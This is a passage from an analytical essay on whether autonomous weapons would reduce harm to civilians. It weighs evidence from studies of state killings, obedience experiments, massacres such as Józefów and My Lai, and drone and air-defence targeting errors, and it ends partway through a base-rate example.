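Autonomous weapons would presumably make armies more capable. A more capable army can find its enemies more precisely and control its own troops better, but it can also carry out a massacre more efficiently. In *Military Capacity and State-perpetrated Killings during Internal Conflicts*, Chae (2025) tested which effect is stronger, using data on 60 governments and 195 rebel groups from 1990 to 2011.

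For each government and rebel group in each year, Chae recorded whether the government's forces had deliberately killed civilians, using a dataset that counts only cases with at least 25 deaths. They had in 35% of cases. The measure of military capacity combined the number of personnel, total spending and spending per soldier. Both this measure and a score for democracy, *D*, ran from 0 to 1. In the main model, the effect of military capacity on the logarithm of the odds of deliberate killing is

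16.2 − 21.8*D*.

This is positive when *D* is below about three quarters, so in most kinds of regime a stronger army goes with more killing. The table shows the models' predictions for a one-standard-deviation rise in capacity.

| Situation | Change in the probability of deliberate killing |
|---|---|
| Full dictatorship (*D* = 0) | +27.8 percentage points |
| Halfway between (*D* = 0.5) | +9.6 points |
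| Full democracy (*D* = 1) | −8.7 points |
| Conflict involves an ethnic group excluded from power | +15.6 points |
| Conflict involves only ethnic groups that share power | −6.1 points |

Chae's explanation is that a government faces fewer consequences for killing civilians who cannot vote it out. In an analysis that left out the type of government, capacity had no clear association with killing because the opposite effects cancelled out.

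These are correlations, and a government planning a brutal campaign may build up its army first. Chae used the previous year's capacity to reduce this problem, but some plans take longer than a year. The effects of money and troops are also only a rough guide to the effects of autonomous weapons. Still, the results count against any general claim that better weapons protect civilians. If the pattern holds for autonomous weapons, they would reduce deliberate killing by democracies and increase it where governments already kill most freely.

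### Why ordinary fighters go along

A government that wants to kill civilians needs people to carry out the killing. *The Roots of Behaviour in War* (Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard, 2004), a study for the International Committee of the Red Cross, examined why fighters take part in such crimes. The researchers used a 1999 survey of about 15,000 civilians and fighters in 15 war zones. They also questioned about 100 current or former fighters in each of four countries (Bosnia-Herzegovina, Colombia, the Republic of the Congo and Georgia), surveyed Red Cross staff and reviewed earlier research.

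People in very different cultures agreed that war should have limits, but they agreed less when the researchers asked about specific cases, such as whether fighters may attack civilians who help the enemy. Fighters can therefore believe in a rule and still find reasons not to apply it to the people they encounter.

Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard concluded that fighters give up their sense of personal responsibility by conforming to their group, because they care about their comrades' respect, and by passing responsibility up to their superiors. Explicit orders to commit crimes seemed to cause violations less often than a lack of clear orders to obey the law, or a hint that crimes would be acceptable. In a journal version of the study, Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard add that people deny conforming and say instead that they obeyed. Fighters' accounts may therefore exaggerate the role of orders.

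The study also describes moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the ways people switch off their moral standards. A fighter may see himself as a victim who has to strike first, tell himself that the enemy has done worse, call a massacre a "mopping-up operation", or think of the people he kills as vermin. Each crime makes the next one easier, since stopping would mean admitting that the earlier ones were wrong. Disengagement protects people from guilt, so a man who has fully disengaged may be quite calm when he kills.

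Some of the findings support Arkin. Fighters who had suffered violence or humiliation were more inclined to commit violations in the short term, partly out of revenge. Knowing the law seemed to moderate this effect.

The study cannot show how much of the violence each cause explains. The researchers began with the hypothesis that conformity and obedience were the main ways fighters gave up responsibility, and they concentrated on causes the Red Cross could hope to influence, which left out most of governments' reasons for killing civilians. They also measured opinions and intentions rather than conduct. Frésard (2004), in *The Roots of Behaviour in War*, the literature survey that accompanied the main report, repeats a sociologist's warning that what people say in interviews has almost no statistical relationship with what they do.

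The study's advice was its most disputed part. Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard thought fighters were not morally autonomous, so the Red Cross should teach them legal rules and press armies to enforce them, rather than appeal to fighters' values. Stephens (2015), in *Behaviour in war*, replied that this relied too heavily on the law. He argued that much unnecessary harm is lawful, and that preventing it takes moral judgement and a professional identity that values restraint. In the Red Cross's 2018 study, Terry and McQuinn largely agreed with him. They also noted that courts reject the excuse of only following orders, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that soldiers cannot judge for themselves.

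A machine whose software followed the law of war exactly would be close to the ideal fighter of the 2004 report, but Stephens's objection would still hold, because the machine could lawfully kill people whom a thoughtful soldier would have spared.

### Obedience without anger

Muñoz-Rojas and Frésard relied heavily on the work of the American psychologist Stanley Milgram, who in the early 1960s studied how far ordinary people would go in hurting a stranger when an authority told them to. At Yale, he asked volunteers to give a man an electric shock each time the man made a mistake in a memory test, increasing the shock by 15 volts each time, up to 450. The man was an actor who received no shocks, but the volunteers could hear him protest. If they hesitated, an experimenter told them to continue.

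Milgram ran many variations, usually with 40 people in each. He described these in his book *Obedience to Authority* (1974).

| Situation | Volunteers who continued to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| The experimenter told them to increase the shocks | 26 of 40 |
| They could choose the strength of each shock | 1 of 40 |
| Two other "volunteers", really actors, refused to go on | 4 of 40 |
| They did a minor task while somebody else gave the shocks | 37 of 40 |

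The volunteers were not venting anger, since hardly anyone gave severe shocks when free to choose. Many sweated, trembled or laughed nervously under the great strain of being told to hurt someone. That strain may have helped some of them stop, and calming them might have led more to continue to the end.

Psychologists have since questioned what the experiments show. Gina Perry found in Milgram's archives that many volunteers had doubted the shocks were real. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that people continued because they believed in the experiments' scientific purpose, not because they obeyed blindly. They note that the experimenter's most forceful instruction, that the volunteer had no other choice, was the least effective. If they are right, an army that wants its soldiers to commit atrocities has to persuade them that the cause is good. Neither criticism suggests that fear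 or rage explains what the volunteers did.

### Józefów, 1942

Reserve Police Battalion 101, a unit of about 500 men from the Hamburg area, offers a test of these ideas outside the laboratory. Many of the men were middle-aged and considered too old for the German army. On 13 July 1942 their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told them to round up the Jews of Józefów, a village in occupied Poland, and shoot the women, children and old people. He then offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen stepped forward, and the rest of the battalion killed about 1,500 people that day.

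The historian Christopher Browning reconstructed the massacre in *Ordinary Men* (1992) from German prosecutors' 1960s interrogations of 210 members of the battalion. He estimates that another 10% to 20% of the men assigned to the firing squads found ways to avoid shooting or asked to stop once they had begun. The men who refused faced no serious punishment.

Browning rejects battle stress as an explanation because the men had not been in combat and had no dead comrades to avenge. He puts more weight on conformity, since a man who stepped out left an unpleasant job to the others and risked looking weak. Daniel Goldhagen's *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996) uses many of the same records but concludes that the men killed because they hated Jews. The records cannot fully settle this disagreement, because men who might be prosecuted had good reason to hide any hatred and to mention pressure.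 But neither explanation depends on fear or exhaustion, and the hatred Goldhagen describes existed long before the men reached Poland.

Many of the men came back from the massacre shaken and bitter, and drank heavily. Their superiors then changed how the battalion worked. In later operations, auxiliaries recruited from Soviet prisoners of war did much of the shooting, or the policemen forced people onto trains to the death camp at Treblinka, where others killed them. Browning thinks this division of labour made it easier for the men to carry on. By the end, the battalion had helped to shoot at least 38,000 Jews and to deport about 45,000 to Treblinka. Similarly, the SS developed gas vans partly because shooting women and children was wearing down its men.

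In this case, reducing the killers' stress helped the killing continue, which is a serious problem for the assumption that less stress means fewer atrocities. But the men's distress also did little to prevent the killing, since most of those told to shoot at Józefów did so despite it.

### My Lai, 1968

At My Lai, by contrast, the killers had suffered in the way Arkin's argument describes. Charlie Company, an American infantry unit, had been in Vietnam for about three months and had hardly seen the enemy, but mines and booby traps had killed or wounded 28 of its men. A booby trap killed a popular sergeant two days before the operation. The company held a memorial service the next day, and afterwards Captain Ernest Medina briefed the men on the operation.

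Intelligence officers had said that ordinary villagers would be at market by the time the troops arrived, so that anyone left would be an enemy fighter or supporter. Several soldiers later testified that Medina had told them to kill everyone in the village, but he denied ordering them to kill women and children. On 16 March the company met no resistance, but over several hours its soldiers killed 347 people by the US Army's count, or 504 by the Vietnamese count. They also raped women and girls. Lieutenant William Calley ordered his men to shoot groups of captured villagers.

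Grief and anger probably made the soldiers more willing to kill. But some men in the same company, who had suffered the same losses, refused. Robert Maples would not obey Calley's order to fire his machine gun at people in a ditch, and others held their fire. Their refusals did not stop the men around them, so a few dissenters may have less influence in an armed unit than in Milgram's laboratory.

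A helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, did more to stop the killing. He landed between a group of villagers and advancing American soldiers, and told his crew to fire on the soldiers if they shot at the villagers. His reports helped bring about a ceasefire order. Senior officers then covered up the massacre for over a year. It came out because Ronald Ridenhour, a soldier who had heard about it from men who were there, wrote to members of Congress and other officials.

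On the same morning, troops from another company in the same task force killed dozens of people in the nearby hamlet of My Khe. This suggests that the planning and intelligence both companies received from above were part of the cause. But the other company had also just lost an officer to a mine, so the comparison does not separate the effect of orders from that of anger. The killings may have required both. Without Medina's briefing, the angry soldiers might have only beaten some villagers and burned some houses, and if they had been calm, they might have questioned an order to shoot children.

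### Crimes that commanders tolerate

Soldiers at My Lai did not need orders to commit rape. Like Manekin, the political scientist Elisabeth Wood separates violence that leaders authorise, which she calls policy, from opportunistic violence. She adds a third kind, practice, which leaders tolerate but do not order, and which pressure from comrades helps to sustain. The Islamic State's enslavement of Yazidi women and girls in Iraq was policy. A soldier who steals a watch against his commander's wishes is an opportunist, but theft becomes a practice if his whole company steals and its officers tolerate it.

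Leaders can often stop such violence when they want to. Terry and McQuinn describe an April 2017 battle in Kodok, South Sudan, in which fighters looted the whole town except the hospital, which was protected only by padlocks on its wooden doors. The Red Cross had asked every side to spare it, and commanders probably also wanted to keep the local population from leaving. The fighters were no less tired or frightened near the hospital than elsewhere. Terry and McQuinn also cite research on the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, which reduced its violence during peace talks and increased it each time the talks failed. This case is weaker evidence that leaders controlled the violence, because fighters may also be calmer during talks.

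Rape also varies too much between armed groups for combat stress alone to explain it. Wood found that the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka committed many kinds of extreme violence against civilians but rarely rape. Their fighters endured a long and brutal war, so the rarity of rape must be partly due to how the group controlled and trained them.

Dara Kay Cohen, another political scientist, compared armed forces and rebel groups in 86 civil wars between 1980 and 2009. Those that recruited by force, through abduction or press-ganging, were more likely to commit widespread rape. She argues that such groups consist of frightened strangers who have no reason to trust one another, and that gang rape binds them together. She supports this with interviews in Sierra Leone, where the main rebel force abducted many of its fighters and gang rape was common. Women fighters sometimes took part, which makes the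 rapes harder to explain by male sexual desire alone.

Groups that abduct people may also be less disciplined in other ways, which could explain some of the correlation. For her comparison, Cohen relied largely on US State Department reports, which miss rapes that nobody reported. Fear has a role in her theory, because abducted recruits are terrified, but she argues that it leads to rape because of how the group tries to hold itself together.

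Researchers rarely know exactly what commanders ordered or tolerated, so they cannot put a reliable percentage on each kind of violence. The answer would also depend on whether one counted victims or incidents. Policy probably accounts for most of the victims of the largest mass killings. In armies whose leaders sincerely forbid abuse, most incidents may come from opportunism, local practices and anger. The surveys of American soldiers cover this kind of army.

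### Fighters who enjoy violence

Some fighters like hurting people. Frésard quotes the philosopher and veteran Glenn Gray, who listed "the delight in destruction" among the secret attractions of war. Frésard thinks that ordinary men can come to enjoy cruelty in the right circumstances, but that this is not a major cause of violations.

The psychologists Roland Weierstall, Thomas Elbert and their colleagues call this enjoyment appetitive aggression. For a 2011 study, they interviewed 269 Rwandan prisoners accused or convicted of crimes in the 1994 genocide. Prisoners who reported a stronger attraction to violence were less vulnerable to PTSD after traumatic experiences. If trauma made people cruel, one would expect the opposite. Enjoyment might protect killers from trauma, or killers haunted by what they did might no longer remember enjoying it. The interviews took place years after the genocide,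 so the study cannot show what the prisoners felt when they killed.

Either way, treating fighters' stress would do little about those who enjoy violence, whereas replacing them with machines might do a lot.

### What a machine would not do

A machine has no desire to rape or steal and no need to impress its comrades. An armed force that used machines would also need fewer recruits, so it would have less reason to abduct people and bind them together through shared crimes. These benefits could be substantial and would not depend on any particular theory of why soldiers commit such acts.

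But soldiers mostly rape and loot when they are among civilians, for example when they search homes, guard prisoners or occupy a town. If machines did only the fighting, the soldiers who moved in afterwards would still have the opportunity to do both.

Autonomous weapons would not by themselves prevent an atrocity that commanders wanted, and might make one easier to organise. At Józefów, Trapp needed hundreds of men to kill 1,500 people, and his superiors then had to manage the men's distress. A few people with enough autonomous weapons could kill as many without persuading a battalion.

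They could also keep a massacre secret more easily. If each person who knows about it has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 63% when 100 people know (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and about 10% when ten know. Real witnesses are not independent, because loyalty and fear can silence a whole unit. The Army also ignored the first reports about My Lai. But without Thompson and Ridenhour, more villagers would have died and the public might never have found out.

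Units that mix soldiers and machines could lose some of the restraint that comes from comrades' objections, because each soldier would have fewer comrades who might object. Terry and McQuinn report that in experiments with Australian and Philippine soldiers, most of the influence of such objections appeared once half of the unit objected.

Relying too much on refusal would be a mistake, though. About a dozen men stepped forward to opt out at Józefów, and the massacre still went ahead. Replacing soldiers with machines would remove people who might take part as well as people who might refuse, and in both of these massacres more took part than refused. Whether the change would do more good than harm depends on what the machines' owners want.

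### A machine that refuses orders

Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that engineers could build machines to reject unlawful orders. The law already expects soldiers to do this. At Calley's court martial, the judge told the jury that obeying an order was no defence if a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known it was unlawful. Many soldiers fail to meet this standard because they fear punishment or do not want to abandon their comrades. A machine would have neither motive, and if its rules were sound it could refuse every unlawful order.

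My Lai seems like an easy case for such a machine. The people in the ditch were unarmed captives, and a rule against firing on unarmed people would have protected them if the machine could recognise who was unarmed. Maples could refuse only for himself, but if a fleet of machines had shared that rule, none of them would have fired.

The main objection to relying on machines to refuse unlawful orders is that the commander's side controls their settings. The intelligence before My Lai treated everyone who remained in the village as hostile. If officers had entered that judgement into a machine as fact, it might have classified the order as lawful. A government planning mass murder could leave out the rule to refuse unlawful orders altogether.

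Governments could make the settings hard to change. A defence ministry could lock them so that a captain in the field had no access, or a country that exported the weapons could keep control of the software. Such a lock might well have stopped Calley. It would protect civilians from officers who defied a lawful policy, but not from a ministry that controlled the lock and wanted the civilians dead. An exporter's lock could restrain even the ministry, as long as the exporter objected to the killing and the buyer could not remove the lock or build its own weapons.

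## Do operators who are out of danger harm fewer civilians?

The people under a Reaper drone cannot shoot its pilot, who may be sitting in Nevada. Remotely operated weapons therefore already free the person who decides to fire from fear for his own life, which is one of the changes Arkin hopes autonomous weapons will make. That person still has orders and other kinds of stress, and he can still be afraid for somebody else. If soldiers' fear for their own lives causes much of the harm to civilians, operators at a safe distance should do noticeably less.

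Some people predict that operators who are out of danger will harm more civilians. These operators can wait, look again and ask a lawyer, but they may also find it easier to kill someone on a screen who cannot hurt them. The same operator might make fewer mistakes out of panic and also have fewer qualms about killing on purpose.

### Moving the victim closer

In Milgram's obedience experiments, moving the victim closer roughly halved the number of volunteers who continued to the strongest shock. When the victim was in another room and the volunteers heard only his pounding on the wall, 26 of 40 continued to the end. When they could also hear his voice, 25 did. The number fell to 16 when he sat in the same room, and to 12 when they had to hold his hand on the shock plate.

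In a smaller experiment, Abraham Rutchick and colleagues (2017) asked volunteers to put ladybirds into what they believed was an insect-killing machine. Volunteers who did this by remote link put in more ladybirds than those in the same room as the machine.

Physical distance may matter less than the way a person kills. Joshua Greene and colleagues (2009) asked people whether it was acceptable to save five lives by making a man fall from a footbridge into the path of a runaway trolley. About a third approved of pushing him by hand. About 60% approved of using a switch to drop him through a trapdoor, and it made little difference whether the switch was beside him or far away. A soldier with a rifle also kills by moving a finger, so this evidence suggests that giving him a drone instead would do little to change his willingness to kill. But the participants were judging an imaginary case, so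 the study doesn't show how people would behave.

None of these volunteers was in danger, so the experiments cannot show whether relief from fear reduces harm more than distance increases it. The experiment in which a cannon fired plastic bullets at police officers changed the danger but not the distance, and frightened officers shot more people who were surrendering. Both predictions therefore have some laboratory support. To compare the two effects, researchers would have to vary danger and distance separately in the same task.

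The older experiments are harder to apply to drones because drone operators see their victims on video. An operator may be thousands of kilometres from his victims yet see them more clearly than a gunner does from ten kilometres away. He can watch a man walk home but usually cannot hear him.

### The hunters of Kherson

Since July 2024, Russian drone operators have attacked people in and around the Ukrainian-held city of Kherson from across the Dnipro River. *They are hunting us* (2025), a report by the United Nations' Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, sets out the evidence. The commission interviewed 91 people from the area, examined more than 300 videos of attacks and worked out the exact location of 124. Most of the drones were commercial models that the Russians had adapted to drop explosives, and the operators aimed them through a live camera.

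The Commission concluded that the operators knew they were attacking civilians, which makes the killings atrocities rather than mistakes. Most attacks took place in daylight, and the videos show that the operators had a good view of their targets. They followed people on foot and on bicycles, sometimes for long distances. In some cases they waited for a car to stop and its passengers to open the doors before dropping the explosive. They also attacked ambulances. The Commission found no soldiers or military equipment near the incidents it investigated.

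Fear for their own lives explains very little of this. The operators were not completely safe, because Ukrainian forces also fired across the river, but attacking a woman walking her dog did not make them any safer. They were not making split-second decisions either. Anger is harder to rule out, because the Commission investigated the operators' intentions, not their feelings. But the messages that accompanied the videos sound more like boasting about a sport than anger. Telegram channels linked to the drone units called the operators "hunters", set the footage to music and mocked the victims. Such language is a familiar form of moral disengagement.

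The evidence also points to commanders. By May 2025 the attacks had continued for more than ten months along over 100 kilometres of river, using the same methods, and the Commission knew of no action by the Russian authorities to stop them. Its later report to the General Assembly (Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, 2025) described attacks across more than 300 kilometres in three provinces, where local authorities counted over 200 civilians killed and 2,000 injured. The drone units all belonged to one group of forces under Colonel-General Mikhail Teplinsky. In July 2025 he briefed Russia's defence minister on a control system that allowed the group to use drones "according to a unified plan" and keep track of them.

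The Commission concluded that the attacks were part of a coordinated policy to drive civilians out and amounted to the crimes against humanity of murder and forcible transfer. It inferred the policy from the pattern of attacks, the resources behind them, the common command and the failure to intervene, and cited no written order. Russia did not answer the Commission's 35 requests for access, information and meetings. Russia has accused Ukraine of similar attacks, but the Commission drew no conclusion about them because it could not reach the territory or interview direct witnesses.

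Kherson also weakens the argument that recording soldiers' conduct will discourage crimes, which is one of Arkin's six reasons. A recording can restrain an operator only if he expects someone who sees it to punish him. In Kherson, the drones filmed the attacks, and channels linked to the units published hundreds of the videos. The most active channel had about 50,000 subscribers and was registered with the Russian state.

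Being out of danger is therefore not enough to make operators show restraint, but it may still have some effect. Under the same policy, the same men might have killed more people, or also raped and looted, if they had been frightened infantrymen in the streets of Kherson. The videos cannot show how often operators let civilians go, because the channels chose which attacks to publish.

Short-range drones continued to harm civilians in October 2026, when the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine counted 68 killed and 380 injured across the country (*Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict*, 2026). Casualties in the Kherson region were lower than in previous months, perhaps partly because of a local ceasefire. These figures do not separate deliberate attacks from mistakes.

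### Ten times the risk per attack

An American study of air attacks in Afghanistan is more relevant to mistakes, because the US military was officially trying to avoid civilian deaths. Larry Lewis, a researcher at the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), examined operations from mid-2010 to mid-2011 for the US Joint Staff. The study became widely known when Ackerman (2013) reported on it in the Guardian. All but a short summary remained classified, so outsiders could not check which attacks Lewis compared or what he adjusted for.

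Lewis found that drone attacks were about ten times as likely as attacks by manned aircraft to harm civilians, but that the average number of civilians killed or injured in each harmful attack was about the same. He later explained the difference between these measures in a reply quoted in Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder*. The first covers every use of force against a target, while the second covers only those that killed or injured civilians.

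Ackerman's article said that drones had caused ten times more civilian casualties, which does not follow from a tenfold risk per attack. Drones accounted for only about 5% or 6% of the weapons that aircraft released in Afghanistan, as the geographer Derek Gregory pointed out on his blog, Geographical Imaginations (2013). If their share of engagements was similar, say 5.5%, their share of the incidents that harmed civilians would have been

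(0.055 × 10) / (0.055 × 10 + 0.945 × 1) ≈ 0.37.

Manned aircraft would still have caused almost two thirds of the incidents.

Lewis and Sarah Holewinski, who then directed the Center for Civilians in Conflict, said the risk was higher partly because drone operators and the analysts who watched the video had too little training in how to avoid harming civilians. In a later report, Lewis suggested that most incidents began with misidentification, as when a crew mistakes men digging a drainage ditch for insurgents burying a bomb. Both explanations concern how an air force prepares and uses its crews, which it could improve without changing the weapon.

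Gregory suspected that the video itself was part of the problem. Operators say they are 18 inches from the battlefield, the distance from eye to screen. He argued that crews who watch over ground troops for hours come to feel responsible for them, and so tend to see any Afghan nearby as a threat. If he is right, operators who are out of danger themselves are still strongly afraid for the troops.

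His main example, an attack in Uruzgan province in February 2010, is a case study rather than a test of the theory. A Predator drone crew mistook three vehicles for an enemy convoy and followed them. Two American helicopters then attacked the vehicles, killing between 15 and 21 civilians. Because the helicopters were manned, a simple comparison would count this as a manned attack, even though the drone crew had helped cause the mistake. Many other manned aircraft also relied on drones to watch their targets, which makes the comparison in Lewis's study less clear.

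A worse problem with using the study to test the effect of fear is that the pilots of manned jets were also in little danger. A former Navy fighter pilot, writing for the Federalist Society, an American conservative legal group, noted that the enemy had shot down no coalition fixed-wing aircraft in Afghanistan. Lewis was therefore mostly comparing people in no danger with people in very little danger. Helicopter crews did face serious danger, but Lewis's public results give no separate figure for them.

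The missions may have differed too. Perhaps commanders used drones against people hiding in villages, where any aircraft would have been more likely to hit the wrong person, or sent drones on weaker intelligence. Civilian deaths could also have been counted unevenly. When a crew mistakes civilians for fighters, the dead are recorded as enemies unless someone discovers the error, which is easier to do on the ground than from overhead video. If troops reached the sites of manned attacks more often than the sites of drone strikes, the true gap was wider than tenfold. Lewis said he would not necessarily expect the same ratio at other times and places, although he expected the risk factors to persist unless the military dealt with them.

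Reported civilian deaths per strike fell during the CIA's drone campaign in Pakistan, while the crews' distance from danger stayed the same. According to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, whose figures Geographical Imaginations reproduced, each strike killed more than three civilians on average under President George W. Bush but less than one under President Obama up to 2014. These counts depend heavily on press reports from a region that journalists could hardly enter. If they are roughly right, something other than the crews' safety made a large difference, such as better intelligence, smaller warheads or stricter rules about whom to attack.

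The CIA also carried out more strikes under Obama, and weapons that are safer for their users may encourage leaders to attack more often. Ann Rogers, who studied Israel's 2014 war in Gaza, argues that drones contribute to civilian deaths because their accuracy and low risk to the side using them allow an army to find and attack many more targets over a longer period. If remote weapons halved the number of civilians killed per strike but tripled the number of strikes, civilian deaths would rise by half. Gregory objected that Rogers too readily accepted the Israeli military's description of its targeting as discriminating. Her point about the number of attacks does not depend on that description, and it applies to any weapon that keeps its user's soldiers out of danger.

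### Eight hours over Kabul

On 29 August 2021, an American drone crew killed ten Afghan civilians in Kabul, seven of them children, with a missile meant for an Islamic State bomber. Three days earlier, a suicide bombing at the airport had killed 13 American service members and many more Afghans. US forces were about to complete their evacuation and expected another attack. Before the strike, they had followed a white Toyota Corolla for about eight hours. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organisation.

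Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the US Air Force, led the official review. Investigators interviewed 29 people under oath. Said found no violation of the law, according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). He attributed the deaths to errors in carrying out the strike, breakdowns in communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for existing beliefs.

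This bias affected how the people watching Ahmadi interpreted a computer bag. The airport bomber had used one, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported, so when they saw somebody hand over a computer bag, it seemed to confirm that Ahmadi was a terrorist. He had also stopped at a place they associated with the Islamic State. Each observation could have had an innocent explanation, but together they fitted the attack everyone was expecting.

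*Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* (Kaufman and Liebermann) reported that the review found evidence that children were at the site two minutes before the launch. The strike team missed this evidence, which was the last chance to stop the strike.

Said told reporters that he had weeks to study the data, while the team had to absorb it and decide within hours, according to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*. The team was also tracking several vehicles and possible threats at once, without intelligence from the ground. An official familiar with the review told reporters that it should be seen in the context of American forces "under stress", according to TribLive.

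The crew could watch the car all day, far longer than a soldier has when a figure appears in a doorway, and the car could not hurt them. This is close to the situation that Arkin thinks should produce better decisions, but the long observation gave the team more details to misread. Their error looks very much like the scenario fulfilment that Arkin describes on the *Vincennes*, although that ship's crew believed they were about to die.

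The team could not wait until it was certain either, because if Ahmadi had been carrying a bomb, people at the airport might have been killed in the meantime. Commanders often use drones because someone other than the operator is at risk.

Said's full report remained classified, so outsiders cannot judge how much of the error was due to stress and how much to poor intelligence or procedures. Writing about the findings, The Intercept (2021) was harsher, saying that the evidence behind deadly strikes is often "razor thin". A single strike cannot establish how often remote crews make mistakes, but the one in Kabul shows that a crew can be safe and still make a fatal error of the kind people usually blame on fear.

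### The strain that remains

Drone crews are in less danger than infantry, but their work can still exhaust them. In a US Air Force survey published in 2011, nearly half of Predator and Reaper drone pilots reported high stress. They mostly blamed long hours, changing shifts and a shortage of staff, rather than what they saw on their screens.

Studies of PTSD among drone crews give varying results.

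| Study | Group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chappelle and colleagues, 2014 | 1,084 US Air Force drone operators | 4.3% had symptoms that met the criteria for PTSD |
| Nelson and colleagues | US Army drone operators | 8.2% developed PTSD within 24 months |
| Gal and colleagues, 2016 | 41 Israeli drone operators | Average depression and anxiety scores were below the cut-offs for a diagnosis |

The Army figure comes from a review, *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, which describes PTSD as about as common among drone operators as among some combat troops, and sometimes more common. The Air Force researchers thought their figure was lower than the usual rates among troops returning from war. Both claims can be true, because rates among combat troops vary widely with how much fighting they see. The two percentages also measure different things, since one covers people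 who had symptoms when surveyed and the other covers new cases over two years.

The Israeli result is the most reassuring but has the weakest evidence behind it. *The contribution of personal and seniority variables* (Gal, Shelef and colleagues, 2016) found low average symptom scores among operators, although 78% had watched scenes from the battlefield. A low average can hide a few people who are seriously ill, and a study of 41 operators could easily have missed them. Operators in a military study may also play down their symptoms if they worry about losing their jobs.

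Comparisons with other pilots suggest that flying remotely is about as hard on mental health as flying manned aircraft. Jean Otto and Bryant Webber (2013) compared the medical records of 709 US Air Force drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of manned aircraft. Once they adjusted for differences such as age and earlier deployments, the two groups had similar rates of mental health problems. But as in Lewis's study, pilots of manned aircraft are a poor stand-in for infantry.

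Some of this distress comes from killing, or from seeing its effects in close detail, so it could affect later attacks but not the one that caused it. The weak link between PTSD and mistreatment in the Iraq surveys gives some reason to doubt that distress makes drone crews cruel. Fatigue is a more obvious danger. Like the exhausted artillery teams who stopped updating their maps, a drone crew on its sixth night shift could fail to notice a child at the edge of the screen. But these studies measured the crews' health without connecting it to the results of their strikes, so they cannot show how many mistakes tiredness caused.

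Unlike a platoon at a checkpoint, a tired remote crew can hand over to a rested one in the middle of a mission, if the air force has enough crews and the new crew learns what the old one knew.

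## Would machines make fewer targeting errors than people under strain?

Software does not get tired, but it can misidentify a target for other reasons. Official inquiries into several mistaken killings are detailed enough to show, at least roughly, which failures were human and which were in the equipment or records.

### An airliner and a hospital

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the plane and killed all 290 people on board.

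When the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, the ship's computers had tracked the plane correctly. Recordings reviewed by a US Navy inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty showed it climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code. But one operator reported a code associated with Iran's F-14 fighters, which his equipment had probably picked up from another aircraft on the ground, and the captain then heard that the plane was descending towards the ship. The inquiry concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role. It called this "scenario fulfilment", an error that the roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks robots could avoid.

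The captain of a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, later wrote that he had watched the same aircraft and judged it harmless. His ship was not in the gun battle, so the contrast supports the view that strain mattered. Poor design also mattered, because the large screens on the *Vincennes* did not show altitude and the crew had to read successive numbers off a small display and compare them in their heads.

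Software that took the altitude straight from the radar would not have mistaken a climb for a descent. Whether it would have held fire depends on its rules. The plane had come from an airfield that had military aircraft, was flying towards a warship in combat, and did not answer radio warnings. Software that treated those facts as proof of hostility would have shot the plane down even if it had read all the data correctly.

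Fatigue played a clearer part in the attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, on 3 October 2015. An American AC-130 gunship fired on the hospital for about half an hour and killed at least 42 people. The crew had meant to attack a Taliban-held building about 400 metres away. In an inquiry published in April 2016, US Central Command blamed human errors compounded by failures of procedure and equipment, and said that fatigue and a high tempo of operations had contributed. The American special forces who requested the strike had been fighting for several days and nights.

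The gunship had taken off early for an emergency, without the usual briefing or the list of protected sites loaded. Its data link failed in flight. The crew believed somebody had fired a missile at them and moved to a wider orbit, where their targeting system was less accurate. The coordinates they had received led them to an empty field, so they looked for a building that matched a spoken description and picked the hospital. When they moved closer, the system pointed to the correct building, but they stayed with the hospital. Shortly before firing, they passed its coordinates to their headquarters, which had the list of protected sites, but nobody there noticed that the hospital was on it.

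A machine could have prevented the killing at Kunduz fairly easily, because software is much better than tired people at comparing two sets of coordinates. But the same software could have warned a human crew, so Kunduz is a better argument for automatic checks than for taking people out of the decision.

### Patriot missiles, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the crews of American Patriot air-defence batteries received wrong information from their computers. On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, killing both airmen, after the software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British inquiry found that the criteria for this class were too broad for the conditions in Iraq. The Tornado's identification signal was probably not working, and the battery's crew could not easily check with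 anyone else because some of their communications equipment had not arrived.

The crew had about a minute to decide and believed a missile was coming at them. Fear may well have made them quicker to fire. But they were afraid because of the software's error, and a fully automatic battery with the same criteria would have fired too.

The next day, an American F-16 pilot's instruments warned him that a radar had locked on to his plane. He fired at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot system, and hit it. On 2 April, after the Patriot system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

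The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, pointed out in 2005 that the Patriot system had many chances to go wrong. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while the Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi missiles. With 60 Patriot units deployed, there were up to about 2.5 million possible encounters between a unit and a friendly aircraft. Even a fault that occurred once in a million encounters could have killed somebody. The board recommended involving human operators more.

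### When fighters are rare

The same arithmetic has more serious consequences when a system looks for fighters among civilians. Suppose software scans a town of 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are fighters. It detects 95% of the fighters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Civilians | 990 | 98,010 | 99,000 |

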